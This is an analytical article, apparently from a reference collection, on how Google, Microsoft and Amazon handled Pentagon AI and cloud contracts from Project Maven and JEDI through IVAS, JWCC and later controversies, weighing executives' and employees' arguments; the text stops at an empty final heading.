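# How Google, Microsoft and Amazon answered the question of military AI after Project Maven

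## Google's withdrawals from Project Maven and the JEDI contract

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense program, begun in 2017, that uses artificial intelligence to find objects in drone video. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew its Maven contract, and it worked on the program until the contract lapsed. That October it declined to compete for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The two decisions set off a public argument among the largest American technology companies over whether to sell AI and computing to the armed forces. By the end of October, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had criticized companies that refuse to work with the department, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had confirmed that Microsoft was bidding for JEDI.

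### Maven and the AI Principles

Google won its part of Maven in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. According to The Intercept (2018), the Pentagon had asked bidders for a machine learning tool to help analysts review footage from 1,100 drones, so that the military could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the company's technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only." Both descriptions can be true, because software that identifies a vehicle in a video frame does not itself fire a weapon, but an analyst may use its output to choose a target.

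Most Google employees learned of the Maven contract from the press in March 2018. Thousands signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war," and nearly a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics asked Google to end the contract. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would stop work on Maven when the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million job, but The Intercept reported that Google had expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

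Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people." It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms," technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The principles still allowed other military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and Google said it would look for more of it.

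Greene did not say that Maven broke these rules. Writing for Google the same day, she called the contract "low-res object identification" intended above all to save lives, and promised to finish it in line with the principles. Google left open how strictly to read the word "directly," so it is unclear whether the pledge would have barred a second Maven. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the data company Palantir took over the work, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion program.

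### The JEDI tender and Google's statement

JEDI was far larger than Maven and much less specific. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and hears contract disputes, reviewed the tender after Oracle complained. According to GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), the contract was worth up to $10 billion and could run for ten years if the Pentagon took up every option. The Pentagon wanted one supplier to host 80 percent of its current applications, including classified ones, for users as far out as the "tactical edge," meaning forces in the field.

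The Pentagon insisted on a single winner mainly for security and simplicity. Its contracting officer argued that staff have to configure links between different companies' clouds by hand, and that mistakes in any link can let attackers in. She also thought that scattering data across several clouds would hinder analytics and AI. A Pentagon official testified that the department lacked the expertise to integrate several suppliers.

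Much of the industry opposed relying on a single cloud provider. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States*, a later lawsuit, Judge Bruggink (2019) summarized the responses that companies had sent to the Pentagon in November 2017. Google warned the department against becoming "beholden to monolithic solutions or single cloud providers." Microsoft, IBM and Oracle raised similar objections, while Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), argued that one supplier would bring consistency and easier maintenance.

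Bids for JEDI were due on 12 October 2018. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that AWS was the favorite and that Microsoft, IBM and Oracle would probably compete too. Google withdrew on 8 October and gave two reasons in a statement that GeekWire printed in full. Google "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles," and portions of the contract were "out of scope with our current government certifications." Google also complained that the Pentagon had not opened JEDI to several vendors, and said it would otherwise have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it."

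Google's first reason was that it had no assurance that JEDI would comply with its AI Principles, not that the contract would violate them. Aileen Black, who led Google's US government business, linked this concern to the complaint about a single supplier, telling Federal News Network (2018) that the single-vendor strategy could put Google in a tough situation under its principles. Her reasoning was probably that a sole supplier would have to host whatever the Pentagon brought, while one of four suppliers could leave a targeting system to another company. But the complaint also had an ordinary commercial motive. Google had been arguing against a single cloud since November 2017, seven months before the AI Principles existed, and companies with no such principles were making the same argument.

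### Why a cloud supplier might refuse

The best argument for Google's decision is that a company renting out computing infrastructure has no say over what its customer runs on it. Much of what JEDI offered was "infrastructure as a service," in which the supplier runs the machines and the customer rents them. Under the Pentagon's own definition, which Bruggink quotes, the customer can "deploy and run arbitrary software" and controls the operating systems, storage and applications. On a classified network, few of the supplier's employees could even ask what the customer was running.

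Under the contract's "New Services" clause, the winner also had five days after launching a new infrastructure or platform service on the US commercial market to propose it for JEDI. A company signing in 2018 would in effect have been offering the Pentagon the cloud products, including AI, that it developed over the next ten years. Greene had conceded in June that Google "can not control all downstream uses of our technology." That made an open-ended military contract awkward for Google, which had just promised not to deploy AI in weapons.

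The Pentagon saw AI as an important part of JEDI. The contracting officer justified the single award partly on the ground that AI and machine learning were "fundamentally changing the character of war," and she wanted the data in one place so that the military could use them. This answers fairly well the objection that Google's pledge covered AI, while JEDI mostly bought storage and computing power. The objection does have some basis in the AI Principles. Under them, Google was to consider whether it was "providing general-purpose tools" or building something custom, which suggests that general tools should worry it less. A bigger problem with Google's argument is that it would also be a reason to refuse any general cloud contract with any military, including one with several winners.

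### Whether Google could have won

GeekWire's reporter thought Google was unlikely to win anyway and, like many observers, suspected that the company had presented a weak position as a moral one. The suspicion rests largely on certification. The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers data classified as secret. Federal News Network reported that the tender called for Level 6, that apparently only AWS held it, and that Microsoft stood at Level 5. Black acknowledged that Google did not meet some requirements. Alfred Rivera, a former Pentagon technology official, told the outlet that Google had also been reluctant to build separate infrastructure for the military or to let the Pentagon inspect its systems directly.

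None of this barred Google from bidding. Microsoft bid without Level 6 and won. According to the court record, bidders needed at least three existing data centers running services with FedRAMP Moderate authorization, a civilian government security standard well below Level 6, to pass the first round. The stricter requirements applied only after the award, and the winner had thirty days to meet those for unclassified work. GAO had upheld this as a reasonable way to screen bidders.

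Some companies bid despite poor odds. Of the four that submitted bids on 12 October, the Pentagon eliminated Oracle and IBM in the first round, and Oracle later conceded in court that it could not have met the FedRAMP requirement at the time. Google did not bid, so the Pentagon never evaluated it against those criteria.

The certification gap shows that Google gave up less than the $10 billion headline figure suggests. Google would have had to spend heavily to catch up in a contest with one winner and a strong favorite. It would probably have lost, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of conviction. The withdrawal isn't evidence of a pretext either, because a company can have two sufficient reasons for the same decision, and Google itself volunteered the unflattering reason, that it lacked certifications.

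The Tech Workers Coalition, an employee advocacy group, gave a third explanation. It said that Google executives had spent considerable time courting military officials and that the company had fully intended to bid. "They only dropped out due to sustained employee pressure," it wrote in a post that appears in CircleID's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon’s $10B Cloud Competition* (2018). As a campaigning group, the coalition had an interest in claiming a victory. If it was right about the courting, though, Google's managers thought they had some chance of winning. Black denied any connection with Maven, but that is hard to accept entirely because Google wrote the AI Principles in the middle of the Maven protest and then cited them as its first reason for leaving JEDI.

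### From JEDI to a shared contract

The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft on 25 October 2019. AWS filed a legal protest on 22 November, alleging errors in the evaluation and bias by President Trump, and in February 2020 a judge halted work on the contract. That April the Pentagon's inspector general reported no evidence that Trump's interference had decided the award, though the White House had limited the inquiry. The same report found the choice of a single company "consistent with applicable acquisition standards," according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears Microsoft’s Cloud Win Over Amazon* (2020). Bruggink, however, had earlier agreed with Oracle that the Pentagon's justification for a single award was flawed, but he let the tender stand because Oracle would have failed the entry criteria anyway, according to Defense Daily's *‘Flawed’ Contract Strategy, Potential Ethics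 Violations Not Enough*.

Amazon's lawsuit was still pending when the Pentagon canceled JEDI on 6 July 2021, about two months after the Court of Federal Claims refused to dismiss the case, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. In the Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, the acting chief information officer, John Sherman, said that the department's needs had changed and that its users now required "multiple cloud environments." Google and Microsoft had urged much the same thing in 2017. The official explanation did not mention the litigation.

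The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). At first it named only Microsoft and Amazon as capable of doing the work, but it did not rule out other companies. In December 2022 it awarded the contract, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2022) said having four suppliers could improve the Pentagon's bargaining position. The contract runs to June 2028, according to Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract*.

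In November 2021 Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene, wrote a blog post explaining why Google would bid for JWCC after staying out of JEDI. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, he wrote that "Google Cloud was not in a position to bid" in 2018 because its technology was not ready for the classification levels and other requirements. He added that under a single-supplier contract, some projects would have been incompatible with the AI Principles. Google had given the same two reasons in 2018, but in the opposite order. The change may mean little, since by 2021 Kurian was advertising how far Google's technology had come, but it makes certification harder to treat as a minor point.

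Kurian argued that no vendor under JWCC would have to do every project, so Google could take the ones that fitted its principles. GovCon Wire reports that his examples were personnel records, recruitment analysis and medical files. The Department of Defense's JWCC work statement, by contrast, lists "greater lethality" among the expected benefits. It also calls for service at every classification level, and Google had just reached Impact Level 4.

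Sharing the contract solves the problem that Black described in 2018, because Google can decline an order. But it does not let Google see what the customer runs once Google has accepted an order. When the Pentagon made the award, Forrester pointed out that Google would not fully control which applications used its technology. If a lack of assurance was a good reason to stay out of JEDI, it was also some reason to stay out of JWCC.

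### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, explained the revision in a blog post, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. The new text commits Google to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights," but does not rule out any category of military work by name.

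Hassabis has played down the change. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner's account of resigning over Google's Pentagon work, reports him insisting that the principles "haven't changed." That could be true of the company's general aims, but the text used to contain a promise about weapons and no longer does.

Google removed the other obstacle of 2018 in the same year, when it obtained Level 6 authorization for Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud service that can run on a customer's premises with no connection to the public internet. The company could now hold secret data, and it had no published rule against building weapons.

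Early in 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, even though the proposal had been among the successful ones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for "launch to termination," which is very close to the work Google's 2018 pledge had excluded.

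Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing" rather than to ethics, according to the fuller text of the Bloomberg report in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. A spokesperson said that Google had "decided not to pursue a bid" so that it could concentrate on work where its models were most effective, but its bid had already succeeded. The spokesperson did not address questions about the ethics review. The records show that several employees on the project were disappointed by the withdrawal.

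In 2018 Google cited its principles first and its practical shortcomings second, and sceptics suspected that the practical reason was the real one. In 2026 it gave only a practical reason, and the suspicion is that the real reason was ethical. Bloomberg's records show that the review came before the withdrawal but do not establish that it caused it, and Google may have been short of engineers for a side project. But an ethical refusal would also have been harder to explain in 2026, because Google no longer had a public rule to cite and, by the time the withdrawal became known in April, had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks.

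## Microsoft's position: Brad Smith's post and Satya Nadella's defense of the HoloLens contract

Microsoft faced a staff protest like Google's and made the opposite choice. On 12 October 2018 a group calling itself "Employees of Microsoft" published an open letter on the blogging site Medium, asking the company not to bid for JEDI. The letter appeared hours after bids were due, according to Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract*, and Microsoft had already submitted its own. The company said it could not verify the letter, but Medium confirmed that Microsoft employees had written it, according to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. The group did not say how many members it had.

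The employees objected to the contract's purpose and its secrecy. John Gibson, the Pentagon's chief management officer, had said that JEDI was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department," and the employees wrote that they had not joined Microsoft to end lives. They also argued that engineers working on general cloud software could not know whether their code would help someone "harm and surveil."

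Microsoft's AI principles already called for systems to be fair, reliable, private, inclusive, transparent and accountable. These principles describe how a system should behave, and a targeting system could satisfy most of them. The employees wanted principles modeled on Google's, according to Washington Technology's *JEDI bid draws ire of Microsoft employees* (2018). They asked the company to decide which uses of its technology were acceptable and which were "off the table," in a passage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An open letter to Microsoft*.

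The letter also answered the objection that another company would take the contract. It asked workers at that company to refuse as well, adding that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position." That is a fair reply to someone who thinks work is innocent if others would do it anyway. But it was a weak plan for stopping JEDI, because workers at every bidder would have had to refuse, including those at Amazon, the favorite.

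### Smith's post of 26 October

Smith set out the company's position two weeks later in a blog post, *Technology and the US military*. The day before, he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had taken employees' questions on the subject. Smith called the JEDI bid an example of the work Microsoft was committed to doing and said the company had "readily decided" to pursue it that summer. He based the decision on three convictions.

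Smith's first point was that Microsoft believed in a strong national defense and wanted the people who provide it to have the country's best technology. He said the company had supplied the Pentagon for four decades. He conceded that the military's record had blemishes, but cited the Civil War and the Second World War as just wars, along with the help soldiers give after hurricanes and earthquakes. These are reasons to trust the military in general, and an employee could accept all of them and still object to a particular weapon or war.

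The second conviction concerned the ethics of AI in warfare, including autonomous weapons. Microsoft would address these questions as a corporate citizen, through "the country's civic and democratic processes." Smith reasoned that the armed forces had already faced such problems with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and that laws and public policy had proved vital in governing them. Civilians control the American military through the executive branch, Congress and the courts. Microsoft would therefore supply the technology, lobby for good rules and leave the government to set the limits.

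An advantage of Microsoft's position is that it doesn't ask a few executives to decide which military operations deserve computing power. Its weakness is that a supplier that waits for the law may finish its part of the work before any rule exists. The United States, for example, used nuclear weapons more than two decades before the first treaty to limit their spread.

Smith's third conviction was that employees were entitled to disagree. He said that some were citizens of other countries and might not want to work on certain projects, and that Microsoft supported "talent mobility" for anyone who wanted to move, for any reason. The company often had open jobs, he said, and its human resources staff would help people look for one, but this falls short of a right to transfer. The offer also covers only the employee's own involvement and does not address the objection that Microsoft should not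 do the work at all.

Smith ended by arguing against Google's course, without naming Google. He wrote that to withdraw from the military market "is to reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about how to use new technologies responsibly. A supplier learns things that outsiders do not, and officials have more reason to listen to it, but a company can lobby Congress without a contract. A supplier's special advantage is that it can attach conditions or threaten to leave. Smith gave that up in the same post by promising that the military "will have access to the best technology that we create," which left Microsoft with only persuasion, a means Google also had.

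Employees had asked what Microsoft would refuse to do, and Smith's post did not name anything. He raised autonomous weapons as an issue but did not say whether the company would build them. His commitment covered only the US military, and he wrote that Microsoft would still "need to work through these issues in other countries."

### Later restatements

Smith put the pledge more strongly on 1 December 2018 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual gathering of military officials and contractors in California. He said Microsoft would give the armed forces "all the technology we create. Full stop," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft will give the U.S. military access to 'all the technology'* (2018). He acknowledged "some angst" among employees and described an email from one who had grown up in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999. He said he understood that person's hesitation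 but mentioned no change of policy.

By February 2021, when Smith testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Microsoft had won JEDI and was building an augmented reality headset for the Army. In *Strengthening the Role of Digital Technology in Defending the Nation*, Smith (2021) told senators that employees "almost uniformly" did not object once the company had explained the military's ethical traditions and its own commitments, and added, "They applaud. Literally." Applause at a company meeting is poor evidence of what silent employees think, particularly when the critics had chosen to stay anonymous.

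The testimony also bears on Smith's claim that engaged companies help to write the rules. He called the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 a model for the world. But he credited them to the recommendations of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, and did not say that Microsoft's contracts had played a part. He also endorsed further proposals from a national commission on AI. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google until 2011, so at least one person with a Google background was evidently still involved in the discussion after Google left Maven.

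### The Army headset and the second letter

In November 2018, within weeks of Smith's post, the Army awarded Microsoft $479 million to develop prototypes of the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). The system was based on HoloLens, a Microsoft headset that lays computer graphics over the wearer's view. CNN (2019) reported that the company could eventually deliver more than 100,000 units. According to the procurement documents, the Army wanted "increased lethality, mobility and situational awareness" and a device that combined night vision, communications, targeting and threat recognition, so that a squad would be the first to "detect, decide, and engage."

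IVAS raised the question of weapons far more directly than JEDI had, because the Army had included greater lethality in the contract's stated purpose. Google's 2018 pledge against directly facilitating injury would probably have ruled out a contract with that purpose, even though a headset does not fire anything and soldiers would also use it for training and rehearsal.

On 22 February 2019 a group of employees sent Nadella and Smith a second open letter, which BuzzFeed News published in full in *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*. The employees accepted that Microsoft had long licensed products to the armed forces, but argued that with IVAS it had crossed into weapons development. They wanted the company to cancel the contract, stop developing all weapons technology, publish an acceptable use policy saying so, and appoint an independent ethics board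 with the power to enforce it. They wrote that AETHER, Microsoft's internal review process for AI, was "opaque" to the company's own workers, and that the contract showed it did not prevent weapons work.

The letter's best point was its answer to Smith's offer of other jobs. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, expecting architects, surgeons and game players to use it. Their work was already in the product when the military use emerged, so changing teams could not remove it. Smith told the Senate in 2021 that Microsoft had staffed IVAS with an "all-volunteer" team, which addresses the complaint for people who worked on the military version but not for those who had built the original.

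Reports of the number of signatories vary widely. BuzzFeed News counted more than 50 when it published, and a representative of the group told Axios (2019) that more than 50 employees, all anonymous, were behind the effort. Organizers gave CNN a figure of more than 100, and a news story reposted in Nexa Center's *Nadella* put it at about 250. The letter was still circulating, so the count may have grown. Even the highest figure is less than 0.2 percent of Microsoft's staff of over 130,000, whereas thousands had signed Google's Maven letter. That helps explain why Microsoft's managers could refuse so readily.

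### Nadella's defense

Microsoft officially replied that it remained committed to supplying the Pentagon, including the Army under this contract. Nadella explained why three days after the letter, in a CNN interview at a trade fair in Barcelona. He said Microsoft had made "a principled decision" not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies" to protect people's freedoms. He added that the matter was about being "a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy," not about "arbitrary action by a single company" or about 50, 100 or even 100,000 people inside it.

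Smith had mostly argued that the military deserved support and that Microsoft could do some good by staying involved. Nadella instead argued that voters choose a government, the government decides how to defend the country, and a company that refuses to sell puts its own judgment above theirs. But one supplier's refusal does not normally overrule voters or the government, because the Army can hire someone else and democracies generally leave companies free to turn down contracts. Nadella's argument would be stronger if only Microsoft could do the work.

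The day after the interview, the international law blog Opinio Juris published a sharper criticism, *Microsoft's Moral Abdication*. The post argued that "withhold" was the wrong word, because Microsoft was developing something new to make soldiers more lethal, not supplying a product it already had. It also argued that selling to a democracy does not excuse scientists from thinking about consequences. Its examples were Louis Fieser, who developed napalm, and Robert Oppenheimer, who told doubting colleagues on the atomic bomb project that the bomb's use was a matter for statesmen. The post said it was not comparing IVAS to the bomb. It allowed that the headset might help soldiers tell civilians from combatants, and that Microsoft might decide after proper reflection that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

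Microsoft's most effective reply to the first part comes from Smith's Senate testimony. He distinguished jeeps, which carmakers adapted from civilian vehicles for the Second World War, from jet aircraft, which engineers developed in secret for the military and later brought to civilian use. Digital defense technology, he said, is now "often more like designing jeeps than inventing jets." If IVAS is a HoloLens with military parts, then refusing to adapt it comes close to refusing to sell it, and "withhold" is a tolerable description. Microsoft could add that the headset might spare soldiers and bystanders. Smith gave the example of a hostage rescue in which troops plan the mission on a digital copy of the building, train in a physical mock-up, and then use the headset to recognize hostages and friendly forces.

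The reply only partly answers the criticism. Smith himself told the senators that IVAS had required "additional product development," and the Army had specified targeting functions that architects don't need. "Withholding" describes JEDI, where the Pentagon mostly wanted commercial cloud services, much better than the headset. The second part of the criticism is harder to judge. Smith's October post shows that Microsoft had thought about the ethics of military work in general, but neither he nor Nadella publicly weighed the likely effects of IVAS in the way Opinio Juris asked for.

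### What became of IVAS

The Army moved toward production in March 2021 with a ten-year agreement worth up to $22 billion, but postponed testing and fielding that same year. When the Pentagon's testing office ran training scenarios in 2022, soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with the first version of the headset than with their existing equipment, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. Some felt disoriented or had headaches, motion sickness, and eye and neck strain. The Pentagon's inspector general warned that year that the program had never defined a minimum level of user acceptance, and that the Army might spend nearly $22 billion on a system soldiers would not want.

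The Army spent about $1.8 billion on the program. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), three successive versions since 2018 had produced no operational capability, and nearly 10,000 headsets were going into storage. In its annual weapons assessment a month later, GAO faulted the program for starting production with little evidence from realistic tests and for never testing the second version in the field. Users found the result "less useful than legacy equipment."

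The Army and GAO disagree about the third version, of which Microsoft delivered about 400 prototypes. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that its reliability and low-light performance had improved enough, but that it would have cost too much to produce at scale. GAO concluded that it had not adequately fixed the low-light problems or the weight on soldiers' helmets. The program never carried out its planned operational assessment of this version, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

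Anduril, a defense technology company, took over the IVAS contract from Microsoft in 2025. By the end of May it was developing military headsets with Meta (Bort, 2025, *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*). The Army soon replaced IVAS with a new program, Soldier Borne Mission Command. That September, Anduril announced a $159 million prototype award, and its rival Rivet announced one for $195 million (DefenseScoop, 2025, *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command*). Elbit Systems of America is also building prototypes.

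As of August 2026, Army Rangers had recently tried out Anduril's first systems, and the company planned to deliver 170 redesigned prototypes for tests starting in early 2027. An executive said the Army could choose a producer in fiscal 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Some of Microsoft's work survives in the successor. The Army is using the 400 later headsets as stand-ins, and Anduril says its design draws on 260,000 hours of soldier input from IVAS, as Seck reported in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026).

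The headset's technical failure weakens the jeep comparison. According to Smith, carmakers designed the first jeep prototype in two days from off-the-shelf parts. Seven years of work on HoloLens did not produce a headset that soldiers could use in combat, which suggests that Microsoft was inventing much more than it was adapting. The failure does not refute Nadella's principle, since a company can be right to offer help and still do the job badly, and GAO put much of the blame on how the Army ran the program.

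The employees' prediction about lethality did not come true either, because the headsets never reached the battlefield. In 2025, soldiers wore some of them while patrolling the US-Mexico border with border patrol agents. This was one of the headsets' few real missions, and border enforcement was not mentioned in the 2019 letter or by Nadella.

### The Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast quantities of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (summarized in Human Rights Watch, 2025). Nine days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms of service prohibited such use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

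On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's defense ministry, including cloud storage and AI. The review was still under way, but it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. He gave the rule behind the decision in a passage quoted by Common Dreams: "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians."

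Whether this breaks Nadella's principle depends on whether the principle covers democracies other than the United States. In 2019 he spoke of "democracies" in the plural, and CNN took him to mean democratic governments generally. Israel elects its government, and its armed forces had already received some HoloLens headsets when he spoke. Nadella's reason, that elected institutions have an authority that companies lack, applies to Israel as much as to the United States. His phrase "institutions that we have elected" could still be read as meaning only the speaker's own, which would match the limit in Smith's post.

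Microsoft can partly reconcile the two positions. It kept selling to the Israeli military, and it presented the decision as enforcing terms that apply to its customers in general. A company can reasonably serve every democratic government while forbidding certain uses, but that position is much closer to what the employees asked for in 2018 and 2019 than to what Smith and Nadella told them. It also requires the company to judge what an elected government's military is doing, which Nadella had called arbitrary when the customer was the US Army.

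Enforcing such a rule is difficult for a cloud provider. Microsoft opened its formal review only after journalists had published their findings, and Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting. Some employees had been protesting Israel's use of Microsoft's technology, and a dozen of them were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab. Smith's 2018 post had promised tolerance for different views and help in finding another job, but not protection for employees who protested.

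Smith did not exempt the United States from the surveillance rule. In 2018 he had promised the US military all of Microsoft's technology, and that promise did not exclude surveillance. If the Pentagon used Azure to store civilians' phone calls on a similar scale, Microsoft would have to break one of these commitments.

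## Amazon's position: Jeff Bezos's case for working with the Pentagon

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and its chief executive at the time, briefly defended military work on 15 October 2018, eleven days before Smith published his post. He was a surprise speaker at Wired25, a San Francisco conference marking the 25th anniversary of the magazine *Wired*, where the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him. Levy asked where he stood on defense contracts after Google's withdrawal from JEDI the week before, according to AFP's *Bezos defends Amazon effort for Pentagon cloud project* (2018).

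Bezos replied that Amazon would "continue to support the DoD" and that he thought it should. If big technology companies turned their back on the Defense Department, he said, "this country is going to be in trouble." The trade publication Data Center Dynamics quoted him as saying of companies that avoided such work, "It doesn't make any sense to me." He called the United States a great country that "does need to be defended," and said part of a senior leadership team's job was to "make the right decision, even when it's unpopular."

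He also separated the country from its government. He said he knew people were "very conflicted about the current politics" and, in an apparent dig at President Trump's immigration policy, added that he would let in everyone who wanted to come. One can reasonably love a country and dislike its policies, but Amazon's customers were agencies of that government, and some of its employees were already objecting to work that helped immigration enforcement.

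### The argument step by step

Bezos was answering questions, not writing an essay, so his argument needs some reconstruction. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The United States is a good country and needs to be defended.
2. Its defense depends on the big technology companies, so it will be in trouble if they refuse to help.
3. A company's leaders must do what is right even when it is unpopular.
4. Amazon's leaders should therefore keep supporting the Pentagon, whatever some of their employees think.

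Bezos's argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is about the companies as a group. Other companies were ready to take the work that Google gave up, so one refusal did not put the country in trouble. Bezos could answer that if Google may refuse, so may every other company. That is a fair test of a principle, but the harm he feared would occur only if nearly every capable company did refuse, and in October 2018 several were competing for the job.

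The premise fits Amazon itself much better. AWS was the largest cloud provider in the country and apparently the only one cleared to hold secret data, so losing it would have hurt the Pentagon. A more modest version of the claim is that a refusal leads to deaths without endangering the nation. Defense One's *Amazon’s Bezos Hits Silicon Valley For Not Working With Pentagon* (2019) reports that Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, said this of Google's withdrawal from Maven.

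The third premise does not help decide which choice is right, because Google's executives could have used it to defend turning down a lucrative contract. It is an argument only against a company that gives in to its staff against its own judgment, which Bezos seemed to think Google had done. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at the same conference that day that employees' opposition was not the only basis for the Maven decision, according to The Mercury News' *Jeff Bezos Says Tech Shouldn't Turn Against the Federal Government* (2018).

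Bezos's conclusion is vague even if we accept all three premises. A company can support the Pentagon by running its payroll and still refuse to build targeting software. Bezos did not say whether Amazon would turn down any kind of military work.

### Good and bad uses of technology

Bezos accepted that technology can do harm. South China Morning Post's *Amazon’s Jeff Bezos says tech companies should work with US military* quotes him as saying that technologies "always are two-sided," that people can misuse them as well as use them, and that "this isn't new." When the conversation turned to social media, he worried that some new technologies would help autocratic regimes "to enforce their will," according to Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos* (2018). But he said people had also written evil books and created fascist empires with them, and that this did not make the book a bad invention. He argued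 that society eventually develops an "immune response" to bad uses, and that the last thing anyone should want is to "stop the progress of new technologies."

Quartz complained that Bezos had treated the problem as a matter of time rather than intent, when a growing movement wanted designers to build ethical considerations into products from the start. The book comparison also suits social media better than military contracts. A printer cannot know what every reader will do with a book, whereas a military supplier knows its one customer and can negotiate terms before delivering anything. An immune response also begins only after someone has been hurt, and the people hurt by a weapon may be dead or living in a country whose complaints have little influence in Washington.

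### How Bezos differed from Smith

Smith promised that Microsoft would press for good laws on military AI and help uneasy employees look for other jobs. Bezos made neither promise at Wired25. He based his case on a duty to the country and on the authority of a company's leaders to carry it out. His case has the advantage of not relying on Smith's doubtful claim that suppliers get a better hearing on the rules, but it leaves open who should set limits on military AI, and how.

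Amazon tried to shape the rules for face recognition. Andy Jassy, who ran AWS, said in late 2018 that the company was educating officials about how to regulate the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon executive defends facial recognition and says company advising government on regulations*. Amazon published proposed guidelines for lawmakers in February 2019. Engadget (2019) reported that by September Amazon was drafting legislation, and that Bezos called face recognition "a classic dual-use kind of technology" for which "you do want regulations." His reasoning applies at least as well to military AI, but in his remarks about the Pentagon he did not offer to help write rules for it.

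### The Reagan National Defense Forum

Bezos returned to the subject on 7 December 2019 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, where Smith had made his "Full stop" pledge a year before. Amazon was challenging Microsoft's JEDI award in court, but according to the Press Herald, Bezos did not mention the lawsuit and took no questions from reporters.

He repeated his 2018 warning almost word for word and told the audience, "We are the good guys, I really do believe that." He was blunter about dissent this time, saying that employees were entitled to their opinions but that it was "the job of a senior leadership team to say no." According to Mehta (2019), whose Defense News report quotes this part most fully, Bezos thought leaders should tell their staff, "I understand these are emotional issues, that's OK," and "We don't have to agree on everything," but that the company is going to support the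 Department of Defense.

In 2018 Bezos had said that leaders must make the right decision. In 2019 he assumed that supporting the Pentagon was right and talked mainly about who gets to decide. It is hard to dispute that leaders make such decisions in companies, but calling the disagreement emotional leaves out the employees' reasons. Reuters' *Jeff Bezos says Amazon wants to work more with the Pentagon* (2019) noted that Google's staff had warned about using an immature technology in lethal situations, which is a technical worry as much as a moral one.

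Bezos also asked, "do you want a strong national defense or don't you?" He began with "I know it's complicated," but the question allows only two answers. Someone can want a strong defense and still think a particular system is unreliable or a particular campaign of drone strikes is wrong.

Smith spoke later the same day and sounded much closer to Bezos than he had in his 2018 post. More than a million people in the armed forces had pledged to give their lives if necessary, he said, so of course Microsoft would provide all its technology: "How could we possibly not do that?" Phebe Novakovic, who ran the weapons maker General Dynamics, had also argued from duty that June. She said that technology companies owed their freedom and platform for innovation to the country's security, so she found their reluctance to work with the government alarming. That debt is a reason to give something back,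 but companies also do so through taxes, and it does not determine which contracts they are obliged to accept.

### What Amazon said about limits

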